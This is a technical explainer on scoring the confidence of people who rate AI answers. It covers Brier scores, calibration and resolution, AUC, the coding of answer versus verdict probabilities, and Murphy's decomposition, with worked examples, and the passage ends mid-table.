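# Calibration and resolution: how to score the confidence of people who rate AI outputs

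## What it means for a rater's confidence to be good

A rater is a person who reads an AI system's answers, accepts or rejects each one, and may also state the probability that it is right. Once someone has checked which answers are right, they can score these probabilities much as meteorologists score forecasts of rain. Ratings can be good in two ways, and they can be good in one way without the other. They have calibration if, for example, answers rated at 80% turn out right about 80% of the time, and they have resolution if answers with different ratings turn out right at different rates.

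### Judging what one cannot check

A rater's stated confidence matters because raters often lack the time or knowledge to check an answer fully. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Non-experts supervising such systems can't easily tell whether any given decision of theirs is correct. Neither can the people who rely on their judgments, so stated confidence is the obvious guide. Bowman and colleagues weighted each participant's vote by confidence, so that someone who was guessing hardly moved the group's answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used confidence to decide, for each question, whether to take the human answer or the model's.

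Good confidence ratings become more valuable as models overtake their raters. While the rater knows more than the model, a disagreement usually means that the model has erred, so an overseer can trust a rejection. Once the model is stronger, the rater is more likely to be the one who is wrong. On the 952 questions that Xu and colleagues held out for testing, GPT-5-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2025) got 68.9% right, and the majority answer of unassisted people got 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only about 9% of questions. So where exactly one side was right, it was the model roughly three times in four, and people would presumably fare worse against today's best models. Human judgment adds something in the remaining quarter of these cases, but confidence helps an overseer find them only if raters are more confident there than where they are mistaken.

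*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites evidence that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot do the checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. One response is to split a hard task into subtasks that people can check, then combine their verdicts into one on the whole task, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes. Overconfidence about the subtasks then carries over into the final verdict.

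### The Brier score

Scoring a rater's confidence requires an event that either happens or does not. Here, the event is that the AI's answer is right. The answer probability, p, is the probability from 0 to 1 that the rater gives to this event. The outcome, y, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The base rate is the share of cases in which the event happens, here the share of answers that are right. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)² over all cases, and lower scores are better. A rater who gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one scores 0, and a rater who does the reverse scores 1.

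Here are four ratings, with a base rate of 0.5:

| Answer | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | wrong (0) | 0.49 |
| C | 0.6 | right (1) | 0.16 |
| D | 0.2 | wrong (0) | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.70, so the Brier score is 0.175. Answer B alone accounts for 70% of it, because squaring makes one large miss add more to the score than several small ones. This rater did somewhat better than someone who said 0.5 every time, who would score 0.25 on any set of answers.

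*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts. Brier added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those of the form now usual for yes-or-no events. His ten example forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 0.3 each time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale.

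The base rate limits what anyone can learn from a Brier score. If a system is right 95% of the time, a rater who gives every answer 0.95 without reading any of them scores 0.0475, far better than the attentive rater in the table. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of cases.

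### Why honest reporting pays

Brier worried about forecasters who hedge, meaning that they state whatever they think will score well instead of what they think will happen. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by misreporting their belief, and strictly proper if every misreport makes the expected score worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. For a two-way event the proof takes one line. If the rater believes that the answer is right with probability q but states p, the expected score is

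q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. A rater who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a score of 0.21. If the same rater reports 1 instead, the expected score is 0.30.

Rules that look as sensible as squared error can fail this test. If the score is the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, a rater whose belief is 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 1. A rater paid by this rule should claim certainty about everything they think more likely than not, so the ratings would no longer show degrees of confidence.

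A proper scoring rule gives raters an incentive to report what they believe, but it doesn't guarantee that their beliefs are any good. The incentive also applies only to raters who are trying to minimise their expected Brier score. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best policy for someone with other goals, such as avoiding confident errors above all. A common way to rescale scores, the skill score, expresses a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. With the Brier score, the gain from hedging shrinks as the number of forecasts grows, but an organisation that pays raters by their scores still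 does better to use the plain Brier score.

Papers differ on whether a higher or lower score is better, so it helps to check which convention each one uses. Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, but most newer work uses the opposite convention, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

### Calibration, resolution and AUC

Two raters can get the same Brier score for different reasons. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into a calibration part, a resolution part and a part that depends only on the base rate.

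If a rater gives each answer a probability of being right, π(p) is the share of answers rated p that are right. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls this the calibration function. A rater is calibrated if π(p) = p at every probability they use. Resolution is the spread of π(p) around the base rate, which is the share of all answers that are right. If a rater uses only 0.9 and 0.3, resolution is high when 95% of the answers rated 0.9 and 20% of those rated 0.3 are right, and zero when both groups are right 70% of the time. A constant rater, who gives every answer the same probability, also has zero resolution because all the answers are in one group. Calibration and resolution are properties of a batch of ratings, so a single wrong answer rated 0.8 shows nothing about either.

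Brier had already seen that the usefulness of forecasts depends both on how well stated frequencies match observed ones and on how often the forecaster uses each part of the scale. He thought the most useful forecasts were generally those near the ends of the scale.

A second measure of how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones is the AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer got a higher rating than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The table above has four pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A is rated above both B and D, while C is rated above D but below B, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. Steyvers and Peters show an AUC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5's confidence in its own answers to multiple-choice questions.

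AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. It plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, where an answer is accepted if its rating is at or above some threshold. Lowering the threshold traces the curve from the bottom left corner to the top right. For the four ratings, the area is again 0.75. In machine learning, AUC usually measures how well a classifier's scores separate positive from negative labels, such as spam from ordinary mail. Li and Steyvers (2025) stress in *Beyond Accuracy* that the AUC of confidence is a different quantity, because it measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect decisions.

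AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. Halving all four numbers in the table leaves the AUC at 0.75 but worsens the Brier score from 0.175 to about 0.231. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a person who reports 100% confidence whenever they are right and 60% whenever they are wrong. Their ratings are perfectly ordered, but none of the responses they rate at 60% is correct.

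Resolution and AUC usually rise and fall together, but resolution compares outcomes across groups of answers with the same rating, while AUC compares the ratings of right answers with those of wrong ones. The two differ most when a rater's confidence is reversed. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that Murphy's resolution ignores direction, so a classifier whose every output is the reverse of the truth has the highest resolution possible. Likewise, a rater who gave 0 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one would have full resolution but an AUC of 0. Full resolution is reasonable here because anyone who knew of the reversal could flip the ratings and tell exactly which answers were right.

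### The reliability diagram

One graph shows both properties. The horizontal axis is the stated probability, divided into bands, and the vertical axis is the observed frequency, the share of cases in each band in which the event happened. With perfect calibration, the points lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Points below the diagonal mean that the stated probabilities were too high, and points above it mean that they were too low.

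An early example is the series of 85 rain forecasts in Brier's paper. When the forecaster gave rain a probability below 0.2, it rained 7% of the time. It rained 29% of the time in the middle band, from 0.4 to 0.59, and only 50% of the time in the top band, from 0.8 upwards. The curve rises because rain was about seven times as frequent in the top band as in the bottom one, so the forecasts had resolution. But the curve is below the diagonal, and the gap widens towards the right. The forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones but gave probabilities that were too high, and Brier advised adjusting the probability scale.

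A flatter curve means less resolution. A rater who always gives the same confidence has a curve with a single point, which lies on the diagonal if that confidence equals the base rate. The diagram also needs a count of the cases in each band, usually shown as a small histogram. A steep curve means little if nearly all the ratings are in one band and the points at the ends come from only three answers each.

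### What different fields call these things

Several disciplines worked on these questions, and their vocabularies collide.

| Field | Stated probabilities match frequencies | Ratings tell cases apart |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | reliability | resolution |
| Statistics | calibration (its failure: miscalibration) | discrimination |
| Psychology | calibration, absolute accuracy (its failure: metacognitive bias) | metacognitive sensitivity, relative accuracy, resolution |

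*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) uses the statisticians' terms, miscalibration for Murphy's reliability term and discrimination for his resolution term. Weather forecasters sometimes distinguish discrimination from resolution. The online guide to checking forecasts run by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists them as separate attributes and assigns discrimination to the view that starts from the outcomes.

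"Reliability" is the most confusing term. In weather forecasting it means calibration, but the reliability term of the Brier score measures calibration error, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) lists "reliability" as a synonym for metacognitive sensitivity, which is a different property from calibration.

Metacognition is a person's monitoring of their own thinking. Fleming and Lau define metacognitive bias as the overall level of confidence, whether or not the person is right, and *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* computes it as average confidence over all trials. This is a looser notion than miscalibration, because average confidence can match accuracy even when individual ratings are miscalibrated. Suppose a rater says 0.9 for half the answers and 0.5 for the other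 half, and 70% of each half are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, but every rating is off by 0.2.

The word "resolution" needs the same care, because psychologists often use it for a rank measure instead of Murphy's term. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, for instance, uses the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, which compares every right case with every wrong one. Gamma is the number of pairs in which the right case got the higher confidence, minus the number in which the wrong case did, divided by the sum of the two. The four ratings in the table give (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Gamma leaves out tied pairs, so it can overstate the skill of a rater whose confidence hardly varies. If 70 of 100 answers are right and a rater gives 0.7 to all of them except one right answer, which gets 0.8, every untied pair is in the correct order and gamma is a perfect 1. The AUC,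 which counts ties as half, is 0.507, and Murphy's resolution is close to zero.

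## Deciding which event the confidence is about

A rater who rejects an AI's answer and writes down 0.9 probably means that the rejection is 90% likely to be right. Under the scores in the previous section, the same 0.9 would count as a forecast that the AI's answer is right, which is nearly the opposite. Whoever scores the ratings has to settle which event each number is about before computing anything.

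### Two events and how to convert between them

The answer probability, p, is about the AI's answer. A rater can also state a verdict confidence, c, which is their probability that their own verdict is right. It runs from 0.5 to 1. A verdict is right if it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

Most raters accept an answer if they think it more likely right than wrong. For them, the conversion is simple:

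- If p is above 0.5, the verdict is "accept" and c = p.
- If p is below 0.5, the verdict is "reject" and c = 1 − p.
- If p is exactly 0.5, so is c, and the number doesn't settle the verdict.

To convert a rater's confidence in their verdict, c, back to the probability that the answer is correct, p, you need to know the verdict. If the rater accepted the answer, p = c, and if they rejected it, p = 1 − c. The answer probabilities can't be recovered from a file that records only the confidences.

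The Brier score is the same either way. After an acceptance, neither the number nor the outcome changes. After a rejection, the number becomes 1 − p and the outcome becomes 1 − y, because the verdict is right exactly when the answer is wrong. The squared difference is then ((1 − p) − (1 − y))², which equals (p − y)². Here are the four ratings from the previous section under both codings:

| Answer | Answer probability | AI's answer | Verdict | Verdict confidence | Verdict is | Squared difference |
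|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right | accept | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | wrong | accept | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 |
| C | 0.6 | right | accept | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| D | 0.2 | wrong | reject | 0.8 | right | 0.04 |

The Brier score is 0.175 under both codings, but other measures change. The base rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because two of the four answers are correct but three of the four verdicts are. The AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.67, because only two of the three correct verdicts have higher confidence than the mistaken one, which has a confidence of 0.7.

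The conversion fails for raters who don't use 0.5 as their cut-off. An engineer might reject a code change that is 80% likely to be safe, because a fault would be expensive. By the definition above, that rejection has a 0.2 chance of being right, and a scale that starts at 0.5 can't record that. Such raters should state an answer probability and give their verdict separately.

It also fails when raters supply their own answer to a question with more than two options. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers to four-option questions. Participants first stated the probability that the model's answer was correct and then chose an answer themselves. When they chose a different answer from the model's, theirs was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. The model was therefore wrong in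 about 61% of these cases, so most of the rejections were correct even though the replacement answers were right less often than the model's.

For such questions, an overseer needs both the probability that the AI is right and the probability that the person is. Li and Steyvers base their model of AI-assisted decisions on comparing the two. The person's best policy is to follow the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are.

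### One rater under both codings

Suppose a rater, here called Rater C, judges 100 AI answers, of which half are right. Rater C gives 0.9 to 50 of them and 0.1 to the other 50, and the results are as follows:

| Answer probability | Verdict | Answers that are right | Answers that are wrong | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | accept | 45 | 5 | 45 of 50 |
| 0.1 | reject | 5 | 45 | 45 of 50 |

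When read as probabilities that each answer is right, these numbers separate right answers from wrong ones well. An overseer who wants to publish 50 of the answers can take those rated 0.9 and get 45 right ones, while a random choice would give about 25.

Expressed as confidence in the verdict, Rater C's ratings are all 0.9, for both the 50 acceptances and the 50 rejections. Rater C accepted five wrong answers and rejected five right ones, so ten verdicts are mistaken. An overseer who can pay an expert to recheck 20 verdicts cannot use these confidences to choose which 20, and should expect to catch two of the ten mistakes, the same as by choosing at random.

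Rater C's numbers are the same in both cases, and only the overseer's decision differs. Answer probability is the one to score for decisions about the AI's output, such as whether to release an answer, discard it or use it as training data. Verdict confidence is the one to score for decisions about the human judgment, such as how much weight a person's vote should get or which verdicts need a second look. Li and Steyvers warn that two kinds of AUC are easy to confuse, which is the same distinction applied to an AI classifier instead of a human rater.

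The two codings coincide for a rater who never goes below 0.5, because that rater accepts everything. They diverge as rejections become more common.

### Full-range and half-range scales

Psychologists have faced the same choice. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) illustrates it with the question of whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. In a half-range task, the participant picks the more likely option and then gives the probability, from 0.5 to 1, that this choice is correct. This rating is verdict confidence. In a full-range task, the experimenter names one of the options and the participant gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is correct. Answer probability is a full-range rating in which the named option is always the AI's answer.

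To count correct choices in a full-range task, Lichtenstein and colleagues used the rule given above. They counted successes among responses above 0.5 and failures among responses below it. At exactly 0.5, they counted half the responses as correct, assuming that the person would choose at random.

Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989), in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, used the half-range method and defined the event as "My chosen answer is correct". They gave the same 29 general-knowledge questions to 62 people in China, mainly psychology students, and 44 American students. The Brier scores were almost identical, 0.226 and 0.220, and only slightly better than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50%. The typical Chinese participant was more overconfident, with average confidence 13 percentage points above accuracy, against 7 for the typical American. But the Chinese participants' ratings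 differed more between correct and incorrect choices. These results concern people's confidence in their own choices, so they don't show whether anyone leaned towards one of the printed options.

That kind of leaning matters a great deal when the option is an AI's answer, and verdict confidence can hide it completely. Suppose a rater gives a probability of 0.6 to 100 answers, of which 50 are right, and 0.4 to another 100, of which 30 are right. Both probabilities are 0.1 too high, so the rater is too generous to the AI. Converted to verdicts, the rater accepts the first 100 answers and rejects the other 100, each with 0.6 confidence. The rater is correct in 50 of the acceptances and 70 of the rejections, or 60% of the 200 verdicts. The verdicts look perfectly calibrated because the overconfidence in accepting cancels the underconfidence in rejecting.

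Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in weather forecasts, most of which were biased in one direction across the whole scale. In laboratory studies with miscellaneous questions, errors across the full probability scale were roughly symmetric, so if 60% of the statements rated 0.8 were true, about 40% of those rated 0.2 were too. They tentatively suggested that forecasters may consider it less bad to predict rain wrongly than to fail to predict it. They also warned that analysing both the probability of rain and the probability of no rain for each day would hide the bias. Rating AI answers is similar to weather forecasting because the question is the same every time and raters may have a consistent reason to lean one way.

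In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 participants answered two-option questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They read answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, then gave their own judgments on a probability slider. For accuracy, the researchers counted a participant as correct if more than 50% was on the right option and as half-correct at exactly 50%. They also recoded each rating as log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the participant gave to the model's answer. Log odds are zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below. The recoding showed that participants' confidence in the model's answer rose after about 20 minutes of online research, even where the model was wrong, which a count of correct verdicts could not have shown.

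The base rate also measures something different under each coding. Recchia and colleagues arranged their questions so that option A was correct exactly half the time. If the event is "option A is correct", the base rate of 50% reflects only how they ordered the options. Lichtenstein and colleagues call the base-rate part of the score "not meaningful" in such cases. If the event is "the AI's answer is right", the base rate is the model's accuracy, here 75%. With verdict confidence, it is the rater's accuracy, which is 90% for Rater C.

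The conversion is mathematically exact, but how the question is asked can change the number a person gives. Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, compared three ways of eliciting probabilities about basketball games and general knowledge. One method gave participants an irrelevant cue, which raised their confidence and worsened their calibration. Asking every rater the same question is therefore safer than mixing the two formats and converting afterwards.

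### When "right" means agreement with a panel

Raters often compare two AI responses and say which is better. Many of these comparisons have no answer key, so the outcome is whichever response a panel of judges preferred. A rating of 0.8 for response B could then refer to at least three events: B is really better, most of the panel prefers B, or a randomly chosen panel member prefers B.

If eight of ten panel members prefer B, the ideal forecast for a randomly drawn member is 0.8. It has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.20. If the outcome is instead the majority's choice, the forecast of 1 does better, with a perfect score of 0 compared with 0.04 for the forecast of 0.8. A rater who is calibrated for individual votes will therefore look underconfident to an analyst who scores them against the majority.

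Li, Li and colleagues (2025) define the event explicitly in *Judging with Confidence*. They trained "autoraters", language models that judge other models' outputs, to state the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer response B to response A, and scored these forecasts against preference labels. Their best autorater's choice matched the majority label in 87% of pairs. But the labels in this test came from a Gemini model that Google's researchers had prompted to take on various personas, with ten labels for each pair. The 87% therefore measures agreement with a simulated panel, which doesn't establish that the autorater picked the better response 87% of the time.

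Human panels can also share a mistake. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. If a panel prefers longer explanations, a rater can be perfectly calibrated to its votes by sharing that preference. Such calibration is useful for predicting what users will like, but not for finding errors.

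### Ratings that are not probabilities

Some raters say "fairly sure" or tick 5 on a seven-point scale. Such ratings have an order, so they can be scored for ranking. Suppose a rater labels 100 verdicts as follows:

| Label | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| sure | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| fairly sure | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| unsure | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The AUC is about 0.71. Murphy's resolution ignores direction, so it doesn't depend on the order of the confidence ratings. Yates and colleagues likewise define discrimination as saying something different, "numerically or otherwise", when the event is going to happen than when it is not.

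Worded ratings can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because "fairly sure" gives no frequency to compare with the 70%. Lichtenstein and colleagues make this point about a 1958 experiment in which listeners used six worded categories to rate how sure they were that they had heard a message correctly. The ratings could show that calibration shifted between conditions, but not whether any listener was well calibrated. Researchers studying the detection of faint signals mostly wanted ROC curves, which can be drawn from worded categories, and they soon stopped using probability scales.

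For ranking, words or steps may work almost as well as a scale from 0 to 100. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* (1996) compared such a scale with two seven-point rating scales and found that the results were fairly similar and the rating scales were just as reliable.

If an analyst decides that "fairly sure" means 0.75, the calibration error tests the analyst's number, so it is better to ask the raters for their own. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) had people sort questions into piles and then give each pile a probability of being correct. The participants performed no better than people in earlier studies who had used other methods, but their ratings could be scored for calibration.

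### What to record for each rating

Six fields are enough to compute every measure discussed so far under either coding. Here are two of Rater C's ratings, with the stated number as an answer probability:

| Item | Rater | Stated number | Verdict | Outcome | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | C | 0.9 | accept | AI's answer right | expert check |
| 18 | C | 0.1 | reject | AI's answer right | expert check |

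Item 18 is one of the ten mistaken verdicts. The outcome column should describe the AI's answer, because readers can use it to work out whether the verdict was right. The file should start with the exact wording of the confidence question, so that later readers know which event the numbers are about. If raters give a number at more than one stage, each stage needs its own row. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, for example, raters gave one before and one after seeing the AI's answer.

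The item and the rater matter because pooled ratings can mislead. Yates and colleagues point out that overconfident and underconfident raters can cancel out in a group's average. A few deceptive items can also distort the results. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, a question most people may answer confidently and wrongly. If many raters see only a handful of such questions, they will all look overconfident.

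The file should record each rater's stated number unchanged. Recchia and colleagues had to replace 0% and 100% with 1% and 99% because they were computing log odds, which are infinite at those values, but the Brier score can be computed without this change. The verdict should have its own column even where it seems to follow from the number, because it settles the cases at 0.5 and shows which raters use a different cut-off.

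The outcome might come from an answer key, an expert, a panel vote or another model, and these sources differ in how often they are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues marked the model's answers to the 336 short-answer questions in their experiments both by hand and with a language model. The two methods agreed on 97% of the answers, so the outcomes of about ten depend on which method is used. If three of Rater C's 100 outcomes were wrong, all of them for correct verdicts, the count of mistaken verdicts would rise from 10 to 13.

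## Splitting the Brier score into three parts

Suppose two raters judge the same 200 AI answers, stating the probability that each one is right, and 140 of the answers are right. Rater A says 0.70 every time. Rater B says 0.95 for 120 of the answers, of which 108 are right, and 0.80 for the other 80, of which 32 are right.

Rater A's Brier score is 0.21 and Rater B's is 0.2155. Lower is better, so Rater A wins narrowly, even though Rater A's ratings don't help identify which answers are wrong. Rater B's ratings do, since 48 of the 60 wrong answers are among the 80 rated 0.80. But that rating is far too high, because most of those 80 answers are wrong. The Brier score combines how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones with how closely they match the share of answers that are right. Weather forecasters worked out how to measure the two separately.

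### Brier, Sanders and Murphy

Brier's 1950 paper gave forecasters one overall score. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, credits the meteorologist Frederick Sanders with first splitting it, in 1963. Sanders grouped forecasts by their stated probability and got two terms. One is the calibration error, and the other measures how mixed the outcomes are among forecasts with the same probability. A group of answers that are all right or all wrong adds nothing to this second term, and a group that is half right adds the most for its size. Sanders called the second term "resolution", although lower values are better.

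Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the mixture term further, into a part that depends only on the base rate and a new quantity he called "resolution". Higher resolution is better. Machine learning researchers still use Sanders's two-way split and commonly call the mixture term "refinement loss", according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021).

Psychologists had adopted Murphy's version by about 1980, but *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) describes it as not very well known in statistics and econometrics. AI researchers now use it too. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses it to score the predictions of Opus, an Anthropic language model, on prediction markets, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies it to people's stated beliefs.

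### The formula

To use Murphy's formula, sort the ratings into groups so that all the answers in a group have the same stated probability. Group k contains nₖ of the N answers. The rater gave each of them the probability Pₖ, and a share fₖ of them are right. The base rate, b, is the share of all N answers that are right. Then

Brier score = REL − RES + UNC

where

- REL = the sum over all groups of (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)²
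- RES = the sum over all groups of (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²
- UNC = b(1 − b)

REL is the calibration error, RES is the resolution, and UNC is the uncertainty. UNC is 0.25 when half the AI's answers are right and shrinks towards zero as the AI becomes nearly always right or nearly always wrong. RES can't exceed UNC, and equals it only if the answers in each group are all right or all wrong.

In the reliability diagram, REL is the average squared vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, and RES is their average squared vertical distance from a horizontal line at the base rate. Both averages weight each point by its number of answers.

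For Rater B, the base rate is 0.70 and the calculation is as follows:

| Stated probability | Share of all answers | Share right | Squared gap from stated probability | Squared gap from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

REL is 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.0655. RES is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.060. UNC is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. REL − RES + UNC is 0.0655 − 0.060 + 0.21 = 0.2155, which is the Brier score.

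Rater A has only one group, with a stated probability of 0.70 and 70% of the answers right, so REL and RES are both zero and the score equals UNC. The next table adds a third row for Rater B's ratings, with 0.95 changed to 0.90 and 0.80 changed to 0.40 to match how often those ratings proved right.

| Ratings | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
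| Rater B | 0.0655 | 0.060 | 0.21 | 0.2155 | 0.19 | 0.786 |
| Rater B, recalibrated | 0 | 0.060 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.786 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For Rater B it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.19. REL squares the gaps, so it puts more weight on the large one. The answers rated 0.80 contribute 98% of Rater B's REL but 84% of the ECE.

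The AUC comes from comparing each of the 140 right answers with each of the 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 5,184 pairs and the same rating in 2,832. Counting ties as half gives 6,600 out of 8,400, or 0.786. Recalibration doesn't change the AUC because 0.90 is still above 0.40.

### Deriving the formula from three sets of forecasts

Murphy's own derivation was long and partly geometric. A much shorter one comes from Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, who compares three sets of forecasts for the same cases. Here they are:

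- the stated forecasts, which are the rater's own numbers
- the recalibrated forecasts, which replace each stated number by the share of answers in its group that are right
- the base-rate forecasts, which give every answer the base rate

Write S, Q and R for the Brier scores of the stated, recalibrated and base-rate forecasts. Then

S = (S − Q) − (R − Q) + R

This is true of any three numbers, because Q and R cancel out. Siegert showed that the three parts are exactly Murphy's terms: S − Q is REL, R − Q is RES, and R is UNC.

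Siegert proves this by expanding the squares. A quicker way uses the identity that showed the Brier score to be proper, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. If a share f of the answers in a group are right and every answer in the group gets the number x, the group's mean squared difference is

f(1 − x)² + (1 − f)x² = (x − f)² + f(1 − f)

Each set of forecasts puts a different number in place of x:

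- The stated forecasts have x = P, which gives (P − f)² + f(1 − f).
- The recalibrated forecasts have x = f, which leaves only f(1 − f).
- The base-rate forecasts have x = b, which gives (b − f)² + f(1 − f).

Subtracting the recalibrated score from the stated score leaves (P − f)² for each group, and the weighted average is REL. Subtracting the recalibrated score from the base-rate score leaves (b − f)² for each group, and the weighted average is RES. If every forecast is the base rate, all the answers fall in one group with x = f = b, so the score is b(1 − b), which is UNC.

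REL is therefore how much recalibration would improve a rater's score, and RES is how much better the recalibrated ratings would score than a constant rater who knows the base rate. Rater B scores 0.2155 now and would score 0.15 after recalibration, so REL is 0.0655. Rater A, the constant rater, scores 0.21, so RES is 0.060. Rater B currently trails Rater A by REL minus RES, which is 0.0055.

These gains are calculated on the same answers used to compute the frequencies. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the split overstates how much recalibration could help when each group has few ratings.

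### What recalibration leaves behind

The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that forecasters can always correct calibration statistically, at least in principle, but cannot improve resolution that way. Rater B's score after recalibration is 0.15, which is also Sanders's mixture term. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) expresses this term as the average variance of the outcomes within groups of cases that have the same forecast. UNC is the total variance of the outcomes, and RES is the part of it between those groups.

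The remaining 0.15 may come partly from available information that didn't reach the rating and partly from uncertainty that nobody could remove with the same material. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates the two. Suppose a closer reading would split Rater B's 80 low-rated answers into 40 that are right 70% of the time and 40 that are right 10% of the time. With ratings of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.10, the score would fall from 0.15 to 0.114. The difference of 0.036 is the loss from information that Rater B's ratings left out. Murphy's formula can't show this loss because it uses only the ratings and the outcomes.

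REL and RES are not independent. Changing the number attached to a whole group affects only REL, provided that no other group already has the new number. But moving answers between groups changes the shares of right answers, so it can change both terms. A rater can therefore lower their calibration error by ceasing to distinguish between answers. If Rater B gave all 200 answers 0.89, the average of B's current ratings, REL would fall from 0.0655 to 0.0361, but RES would fall to zero and the Brier score would worsen to 0.2461.

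Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, also point out that if two forecasters have the same Brier score, neither can be better on both calibration and resolution. With UNC fixed, equal scores mean equal REL − RES, so the one with the lower calibration error must also have the lower resolution.

### What the uncertainty term does to comparisons

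UNC is the same for all raters who state answer probabilities for the same answers, so it cancels when an overseer compares their scores. It doesn't cancel when the raters judged different answers. Yates describes two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23. The first had the better score, but 10% of that diagnostician's patients had the disease, so UNC was 0.09. Among the second's patients, 45% had it, so UNC was 0.2475. Subtracting UNC from each score leaves 0.04 for the first, who did worse than someone who always stated the base rate, and −0.0175 for the second, who did better.

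Subtracting UNC removes only the effect of the overall base rate. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of 100 maths questions and 50% of 100 law questions. A rater who gives every maths answer 0.9 and every law answer 0.5, without reading any of them, is calibrated and has a resolution of 0.04. An overseer who already knows the AI's accuracy by subject learns nothing from these ratings.

Siegert's derivation offers a way to deal with this. He recommends comparing forecasts with whatever one would use without them, which need not be the overall base rate. In the example, the overseer would use the accuracy for each subject as the reference. This reference has a Brier score of 0.17, the same as the rater's, so the rater's resolution measured against it is zero. Siegert illustrates the effect with predictions of European summer temperatures, using a score for continuous quantities that is related to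 the Brier score. When he replaced the long-run average with a reference based on the previous summer, the resolution term fell by 45% and the calibration term did not change.

The choice of event changes UNC as well. Rater C, from the previous section, gave 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 were right, and 0.1 to 50 others, of which five were right. The formula gives these results under the two codings:

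| Event | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
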